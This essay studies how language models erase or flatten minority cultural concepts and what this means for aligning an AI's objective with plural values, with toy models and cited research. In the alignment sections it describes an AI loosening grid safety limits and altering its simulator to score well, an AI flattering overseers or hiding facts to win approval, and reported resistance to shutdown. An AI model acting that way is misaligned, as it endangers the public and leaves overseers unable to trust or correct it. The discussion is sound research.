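If a model relies on English concepts, it may give non-English words meanings that only their English translations have. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, give the example of *cravate*, French for "necktie". Because English speakers use "tie" for both neckties and fastenings, a model wrote a French sentence about someone who pulls a horse's saddle with a necktie.

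To measure how often this happens, the researchers took the 100 English words with the most meanings in a standard database and had GPT-4o translate them into nine languages. They then asked 16 models for five meanings of each translated word, and a separate model checked the answers against dictionaries. On average, the share of meanings missing from the dictionary ranged from 20 per cent for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, to 41 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers translated the Llama models' rejected meanings into English, about 70 per cent were valid meanings of an English word.

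The 70 per cent figure is suggestive, but the words were on the list because they have many meanings in English, so even a guess had a good chance of matching one. Many words also don't have five meanings, so a model asked for five would sometimes have had to invent one. About 41 per cent of the Spanish meanings failed the check, compared with 19 per cent of the Italian ones, which is odd because models learn from a great deal of Spanish text. Badanin and colleagues suggest several explanations, including gaps in the dictionary.

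The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much English has displaced other meanings. It covers only widely spoken languages and mostly models from 2024 and 2025. It also starts from English words, so it can detect an English meaning that has spread into Hindi but not a Hindi concept that has disappeared.

### Leaving places out and simplifying them

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) separately measures two kinds of erasure: omission, where a model doesn't mention a culture at all, and simplification, where it mentions the culture but gives a one-sided picture.

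In a test for simplification, PaLM, a Google model from 2022, wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and raters marked the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions had the most cultural content were in the West, and nine of the ten with the least were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African and Asian cities were more likely to discuss the economy. One description of Mogadishu was entirely about civil war.

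To test for omission, they gave PaLM 2, its successor, prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and collected 280 answers. Eight of the world's 22 regions never came up, including Polynesia, the Caribbean and most of sub-Saharan Africa. Southern Europe appeared in 49 per cent of answers. The only Northern European city the model recommended was London.

A model can recommend only a few cities at a time, so it has to leave most of them out. The concern is that it leaves out the same ones every time. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) attributes this tendency partly to models learning to predict the next word, which favours common continuations over rare ones.

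A model's settings can exaggerate the effect. The "temperature", T, changes the probability p of each next word to a value proportional to p^(1/T), so a temperature below 1 favours the likelier words. Suppose a model gives London a probability of 80 per cent and Dublin 20 per cent. At the temperature of 0.7 used for PaLM 2, London's share rises to about 88 per cent. At a temperature of zero it would be 100 per cent, and Dublin would never appear, even though the model had learned about it.

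Something similar may have happened with the missing regions. PaLM had described Nairobi, Lagos and Havana when asked about them, so PaLM 2 probably had some information about East Africa, West Africa and the Caribbean. But mentioning a city doesn't ensure that local concepts are represented accurately. A travel guide could mention Auckland in every answer and still misrepresent Māori ideas about the land the city stands on.

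*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a kind of simplification that lists of facts would miss. Researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries and compared the answers. All eight treated a country's food much like its currency, as largely unconnected to its neighbours', although real cuisines share ingredients and cooking methods across borders. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. If models learn cultural facts as separate labels, concepts that depend on others, such as kaitiakitanga, are particularly at risk of being oversimplified.

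### Metaphors for death

A question that names no culture may still get a culturally specific answer. To test how often this happens, Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had Gemini 3 Flash Preview complete sentences such as "Death is like ...". The prompts covered five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom), and each prompt either asked for a metaphor from the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil or named no culture. The researchers collected 20 answers to each prompt, for a total of 600 metaphors, all in English. They then used another model to represent each metaphor as a point in a space where metaphors with similar meanings are close together.

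They then tested, for each of the five concepts, whether the default answers were closer to the American answers than to those for each of the other four cultures. The default was significantly closer to the American answers in six of these 20 comparisons and to the other culture's answers in two. The other 12 showed no clear difference. Chance could explain those two and the weakest of the six, but it is unlikely to explain the other five, which all concerned time or death. The researchers found no American default for family.

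The model had learned some non-Western ideas. When asked for an Indian metaphor for death, it wrote about a clay pot shattering and the air inside rejoining the sky in 17 of 20 answers. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. For China, most answers described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. But the answers reduce India to a single image from one tradition, and many Indians are Muslims, Christians or Hindus of other schools. When the prompt named a culture, the model replaced its usual default with a narrower one.

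This is a small study of one model, without human judges, but the model is newer than those in most of the other experiments here.

### Recognising and explaining Igbo customs

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues used material from Igbo communities to write 296 questions about topics such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. One question was how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. The researchers asked language models each question in both English and Igbo, once as multiple choice with four options and once with a short explanation required. An Igbo linguist graded the explanations for 59 of the questions.

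On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87 per cent of the time, but only 2.3 per cent of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on both measures, at 97 and 26 per cent. None of the other six models got more than 4.5 per cent of its explanations fully right.

The multiple-choice scores probably overstate the models' ability. One question is about a proverb on sharing first with the extended family and then with the nuclear family. One wrong answer is to give each individual a strictly equal portion to promote "absolute egalitarianism". Someone who knew nothing about the Igbo might rule that out. The explanation scores, however, depend on one linguist's judgment, and a more lenient grader might have given more credit for partly correct answers. Most of the models were also small or old.

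Switching from English to Igbo made most models less fluent but didn't significantly change their accuracy about Igbo culture. They were already inaccurate in English, so translation wasn't the main problem. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average score for cultural accuracy was 0.24 out of 2 when everything was in English and 0.78 when everything was in Igbo. It had evidently learned some things about the culture that it didn't use in English.

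Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other models' explanations. Its scores closely matched the linguist's for fluency but hardly matched them for cultural accuracy, where they were much too high. Other studies that use models to judge cultural content may have the same problem.

### Recovering local concepts

Small changes to a prompt can bring out local knowledge. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

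Researchers tested seven models with questions about names, cities and customs, each offering a local answer and an American one. They compared asking in the local language with asking in English and adding a statement such as "I live in Turkey". The share of local answers was usually more than 10 percentage points higher with the English question and added statement, and 68 points higher for one small model in Bengali. The gap was smaller in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, it fell from 37 points at 8 billion parameters to 20 points at 70 billion.

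Even a single word, such as the name of a local dish, closed much of the gap. A mixture of meanings should produce this effect. Suppose one text in 1,000 comes from a certain community, and one of its words is 10,000 times as common in that community's texts as elsewhere. Seeing the word should raise the probability that the text comes from that community from 0.1 per cent to about 91 per cent. A community with little text can therefore get the right meanings if the model has learned them and the community's members give it a strong enough clue.

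Naming a country in the prompt also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, as with the clay pots. Steering seems to reduce this problem. Veselovsky and colleagues steered a model using the average difference between its activations with and without a statement of where the user lived. The steered stories were less stereotyped than those from prompts that named the country. Steering also raised the share of local answers to questions about names from 61 per cent to about 74 per cent, though naming the country raised it to 91 per cent.

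In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They then strengthened the features most typical of a country. When no country was mentioned, about 60 per cent of the answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, were closest to the features for the United States or the United Kingdom. Strengthening a country's features produced rarer cultural details than telling the model where the user was from, winning 53 per cent of comparisons and losing 17 per cent. However, AI judges made these comparisons, and the Igbo study gives some reason to doubt them.

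One feature in Gemma responded to olives and olive oil, and was typical of Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The answers in MBZUAI's article lacked this sort of regional connection. Models may therefore contain at least some of these connections without reflecting them in their answers.

Steering doesn't always work. It worked well for Thailand, but for Egypt it did worse than an ordinary prompt unless the prompt also named the country. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), steering towards a language improved accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some settings reduced it. The 22 countries Khanuja and colleagues studied each had at least 500 statements about them in an existing collection, and none was in sub-Saharan Africa. Their study is good evidence that models underuse what they have learned about Thailand or Greece, but it provides little evidence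 about a group the size of Ngāti Awa.

### Telling a lost concept from an unused one

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, which have probably learned more about small communities. Repeating the experiments on those models would be worthwhile, but most weren't designed to distinguish concepts a model has lost from concepts it has but doesn't use.

A better test would give a model information about each case gradually. For example, a researcher could ask whether Moutohorā would have a better future with a petrel harvest or without one. The cases would have to be unpublished, so that the model couldn't repeat an answer from its training text.

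| What the prompt adds | What good answers would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model uses the concept by default |
| That the user is from Ngāti Awa | It has learned the concept but needs a clue about who is asking |
| The word "kaitiakitanga" | It has learned the concept but needs to hear its name |
| A full explanation of the concept | It can apply the concept once someone teaches it |

If the answers were good only with the full explanation, the model probably hadn't learned the concept, or had learned it too poorly to use. The test would also need a control, such as a prompt that names a different community, to check whether any mention of an Indigenous group makes the model favour traditional harvests. People from Ngāti Awa would have to judge both the model's answers and its reasons, because it could pick the right future for the wrong reason.

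Even then, a failure wouldn't reveal whether the model had once learned the concept and lost it. To find out, researchers would need versions saved during training, like the 26 versions of EuroLLM. If an earlier version could apply a concept and a later one couldn't, the training in between must have suppressed or erased it. *MoRFI* (2026) describes a way to investigate which happened, using ordinary facts such as the capitals of countries. Researchers steered models that had become less accurate after further training, and measured how much of the improvement consisted of facts that a reference model had known. Steering recovered some of these facts, so the further training had suppressed rather than erased them. Nobody seems to have tried this with a minority community's concepts.

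Recovering a concept from a model shows that it was there, but failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that it was absent. Hsieh and Lian found a pattern in how models represented Yami, but intervening on language-specific neurons showed no clear advantage over intervening on random ones. A concept might likewise be present in a form that today's methods can't bring out. To someone from Ngāti Awa who needs an answer now, such a model would be little more useful than one that had never learned the concept.

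## What follows for aiming an AI's objective at human values

A wrong concept does no harm if it leads to the same choice as the right one. After the sewage spill at Lake Taupō, an AI that aimed at "guardianship" and an AI that aimed at kaitiakitanga would probably both have closed the water. Two concepts lead to different choices only when they rank some of the available options differently, like the two futures for Moutohorā. The harm therefore depends on which decisions the AI makes and how many options it has.

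### An invented example

Suppose an island has a budget of ten units to split between protecting seabirds, x, and teaching young people to harvest them, y. Group A, with 90 per cent of the population, values a split at √x. Group B, with the other 10 per cent, values it at √x + √y. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Group A sees no difference between two futures that differ only in y, but B does.

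A blend weighted by population gives the AI this objective:

0.9√x + 0.1(√x + √y) = √x + 0.1√y.

Value rises at a rate of 1/(2√x) as x increases and 0.1/(2√y) as y increases. At the best split these rates are equal, so √y = 0.1√x and y is a hundredth of x. The AI therefore picks x = 9.90 and y = 0.10. B values this split at 3.46, compared with 4.47 for its own best split of x = 5 and y = 5.

If the decision concerns B alone, B loses 23 per cent under the blend and nobody benefits. An AI that used B's own concept would avoid the whole loss.

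But if the split binds both groups, the blend is the same formula as a population-weighted sum of the groups' separate values. Building a separate value model for each group and adding up the results would therefore change nothing. In this case, B's complaint is about the weights, not the concepts. If the two groups counted equally, the objective would be √x + 0.5√y, and the AI would choose x = 8 and y = 2. B would get 4.24, and A would fall from 3.15 to 2.83.

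When a minority's concept has a small weight in an AI's objective, the AI can act almost as if the concept weren't there. In this example the ratio of y to x is the square of B's weight, so if B has 1 per cent of the population, the AI would spend one ten-thousandth as much on y as on x. If the groups valued the split at x and x + y, without the square roots, the AI would spend nothing on y.

### Where the equivalence fails

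The blend matches the weighted sum only if the two groups' values can be compared on one scale and the weights are population shares. A model that learns from text may instead weight groups by how much they write. The blend must also include y, as B understands it. A majority concept system would drop y and choose 10 and 0, leaving B with 3.16.

The AI also has to average the groups' values rather than their concepts, which can give a different answer, as with the dinner guests. Finally, the formula has to include any limit that a group refuses to cross. Suppose B treats y below 1 as a violation, because the skill dies out when teaching falls below that level. A developer who fitted the blend to ordinary cases, all with y above 1, would get √x + 0.1√y. The AI would still choose y = 0.10, which is low enough for the skill to die out.

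A weighted sum that included the violation could give a different answer. Moving to 9 for A and 1 for B lowers √x + 0.1√y by only 0.078. Since B's values have a weight of one tenth, the move is worthwhile if a violation lowers B's value by more than 0.78 on its own scale. A's value, √x, would fall by less than 5 per cent. B's complaint is again about concepts, because the blend has no threshold at 1.

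B might hold that nothing could make up for a violation. No finite penalty can represent that view, and an infinite one would let any group, however small, block a plan by declaring a limit that must never be crossed. Developers would need a separate rule, such as "y must be at least 1", and someone would have to decide which limits deserve such a rule.

### Stronger optimisation

Here we ignore the line at 1 and assume that the island's staff start from an even split and limit how far the AI can move that split. The AI's objective is the blend throughout.

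| Units the AI may move | Its choice of x and y | B's loss compared with 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 7 and 3 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 9 and 1 | 11% |
| No limit | 9.90 and 0.10 | 23% |

An objective that looks harmless in a weak AI can do damage in a stronger one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, test scores become a worse measure of pupils' ability the more teachers teach to the test.

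The best-known formal result, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), concerns an AI whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. The person wants more of every feature, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible value there. If one were any higher, the AI could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective.

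Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the omitted features can go. On the island y can't fall below zero, so leaving it out costs B 29 per cent and no more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions:

- For every level of value u, the set of states that are affordable and worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must end in something either impossible or bad.
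- At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens when the objective includes any other two of the four.

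Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too strong and too weak. It excludes anyone whose values have a floor, as B's do at zero. Even when the condition holds, a person may end up better off than before, because an omitted feature may reach its minimum before its decline has done much damage.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Optimising without the feature will then eventually leave the person worse off than at the start. B meets this condition if the island now has an even split, since B has 4.47 and could never get more than 3.16 with y at zero. But if the island now spends only one unit on each, B has 2, and an AI that ignored y would still improve on that. The communities most at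 risk are therefore those that still have a lot of what the AI leaves out, such as a living tradition of harvesting.

An averaged set of concepts usually keeps a minority's features but gives them little weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that likewise include everything people care about but trade it off at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no feature can rise without another falling. They prove that in a bounded world, some wrongly weighted objective will bring human value down to η or lower if and only if this frontier contains a state worth η or less.

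On the island, every split that spends all ten units is on the frontier. The worst splits for B put all ten units into x or all ten into y, and each is worth 3.16 to B. Fully optimising any objective that values both x and y would therefore leave B with at least 3.16. But in a world whose frontier contains a disaster, some set of weights would lead to it. Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that, across the distributions it discusses, heavy optimisation stays useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure.

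Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The AI could leave unchanged any features omitted from its objective, but that is hard if nobody has told it what they are. Or people could keep updating the objective, which can work if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from intervening.

Neth objects that choosing the right updates requires measuring the same things that were too hard to measure before. A simpler rule is to stop the AI when things start getting worse. On the island, B would notice the lessons disappearing long before A noticed anything, so the rule would protect B only if B had the power to stop the AI.

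### Is a shared core enough to avoid catastrophe?

Communities disagree about households and harvests, but practically everyone wants to eat, breathe and see their children grow up. Someone might therefore argue that an AI needs only these shared values to avoid a catastrophe, because it wouldn't kill minorities even if it served them badly.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives a reason to think the core would be easy to learn. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because it would threaten their health. An AI could reason from some values to others in the same way, and so work out how people feel about a new kind of catastrophe without having seen anyone react to one.

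However, knowing that people dislike catastrophes does not guarantee an objective that avoids them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them and changes the simulator to keep its results good. This creates a serious risk of a huge blackout, even though everyone agrees on what a blackout is. The designers could fix this fault once they found it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

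Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much information a safe objective needs. They assume a very capable AI with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, developers must supply at least k/p bits about what people value, where k grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The term p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most achievable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The AI needs a long list of safe outcomes because most of them will turn out to be impossible. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

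The result assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extended version lets similar outcomes share a value, but still treats different groups of outcomes as unrelated. De Font-Reaulx, by contrast, thinks people's values are connected and therefore predictable. The disagreement is largely about how far an AI can generalise from the values it has learned. Even de Font-Reaulx expects generalising correctly to become harder as AI systems gain influence over more kinds of outcome.

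The core of shared values may also be too vague to use as an objective. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that the overlap between people's values shrinks as more people are included. The values that remain are abstract ones, such as justice and welfare, and people agree on them partly because the words are so vague. If an AI maximised only the core, its objective would also omit everything else people value.

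The shared core is more promising as a limit on what an AI may do. An AI with an ordinary task could reject any plan that would poison the water supply, whatever else the plan achieved. Marklund and colleagues lend this some support, because they also prove that an AI with suitably limited capabilities can do some good with an imperfect objective. This limit could prevent many catastrophes, but it would not prevent every loss that a community regards as catastrophic, such as the destruction of its burial grounds, which can happen without anyone dying.

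### Carrying values into a new ontology

An AI may also change its own concepts as it learns, and its objective may no longer apply once it does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an "ontological crisis" as a case where things we value turn out not to be part of a better model of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent that searches its model for the objects named in its objective. If it finds no match, the agent either fails or keeps looking.

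De Blanc (2011) introduced the term "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and models temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it isn't obvious what the goal means.

De Blanc's solution is to translate the new ontology back into the old one. Let U give the value of each state in the old ontology, O₀. The agent needs a function φ that maps each state s of the new ontology, O₁, to a state of O₀ or to a probability distribution over such states. It can then value s at U(φ(s)), or at the average of U weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc adds a map from O₀ to O₁ and looks for the pair that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions.

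De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new middle position with the two old middle positions, each with a probability of about a half. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end.

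De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal.

The pointers problem has much the same form, with the community's concepts as the old ontology and the AI's as the new one. Suppose a community distinguishes beaches with graves from beaches without them, and values digging at 0 on the first kind and 1 on the second. If the AI's model has only one kind of beach, φ might assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the community's two kinds, and the AI would value digging at 0.5 on both. The translation has then averaged the values even though only one community is involved. Matching predictions doesn't help, because the AI's model makes no predictions about graves. A faithful translation must exist if the concept is a natural latent and the theorem's other conditions hold.

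De Blanc's agent also replaces its ontology because it believes the new one is more accurate, but a community may have no reason to believe an AI's model is more accurate. The AI may revise its model again, so a community that has approved one translation would need to check the next.

### Four targets

Developers could aim an AI at a single concept, at each community's own concept, at several possible concepts with a rule for deferring to people, or at a community's own way of making decisions.

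A single written concept is the easiest target for outsiders to check, and it gives communities common terms for joint decisions. It fails when a decision concerns only one community or when it leaves out a feature or distinction that matters. People from the majority may not notice these failures. On the island, A gets 3.15 out of a possible 3.16, so testers from A would find almost nothing wrong. If the concept is learned in training rather than written down, even the developers can check it only indirectly.

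If each community had its own pointer, the AI would use B's concept for B's affairs, and B would get its 4.47. In joint decisions, everyone could still see B's line at 1 and how much each plan required of B. But pointers don't determine how much weight each community should have.

A pointer can also pick out the wrong thing. An AI that had learned only which things elders call tapu could meet its objective by changing what they call tapu. Such mistakes are hard to catch because the elders who can judge the AI's decisions can't see inside the model, and the developers who can examine it may not know the concept.

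Testing the AI on many cases helps but can't rule out a disaster. Cross and colleagues consider a world described by continuous quantities and a test on randomly chosen states. They prove that for any imperfect test, however strict, some objective can pass it and still give its highest score to the worst possible state. To construct such an objective, they take the true values and add a narrow spike at that state, which random testing would almost never find. They consider this objective unnatural and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

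Making an AI uncertain about which concept applies does not by itself make it safer, because its objective stays the same. Suppose the island concerns only one group, and the AI assigns a 90 per cent chance that the group is A and a 10 per cent chance that it is B. The expected value of a split is then 0.9√x + 0.1(√x + √y), which is identical to the blend.

The AI benefits from asking which group it is serving, because it could then choose 10 and 0 for A or 5 and 5 for B. Knowing the group raises the expected value from 3.18 to 3.29, so asking is worthwhile if the asking itself reduces that value by less than about 0.11. Asking would be worth more if B's line were also at stake.

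Deference fails when every candidate concept leaves out the same thing. Neth makes this point about using a set of proxies instead of one. If none of the AI's candidates includes y, they all give x = 10, and the AI has no reason to ask. Developers can test whether an AI asks when known concepts conflict, but usually only the community will notice when the AI should have asked and didn't. The AI also has to accept the answer, even if it is to switch the AI off. Neth reports some evidence that language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

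The remaining target is the community's own process of judgement. The AI would submit its plans to the people in authority and accept their answer. These people could deal with cases nobody had foreseen and change their minds, as Ngāti Awa did when they allowed people to take petrels again. Members don't need technical knowledge to check whether the AI did what they decided, but they would need independent experts to check whether it had described its plan honestly.

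LaCroix discusses a related "fair process" view, which says an AI can count as aligned if people accept the procedure that set its objectives, even if they disagree about values. He objects that a fair procedure doesn't correct a faulty measure or reveal what happens inside a model. People with more power and expertise will also have more influence over the procedure. Within a community, these people may be the leaders dissenters most want to challenge.

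The AI also has to actually consult the elders. If it predicts what they would decide, it is relying on a value model again, with all of that model's mistakes. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that judge actions directly. The elders' approval is an outcome, so a capable AI rewarded for it might get it by flattering them or leaving out awkward facts. A rule that the AI must disclose its plan and wait for permission applies to its actions, so breaking the rule can't count as success.

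Developers would probably have to combine these targets, because a community can't meet about every small decision and its own process can't settle a dispute with another community. On the island, A and B could agree on weights before the AI started work. The AI could then use both groups' concepts to propose a budget each year, and ask when it was unsure what a group meant. B would decide on any plan that took y below 1.
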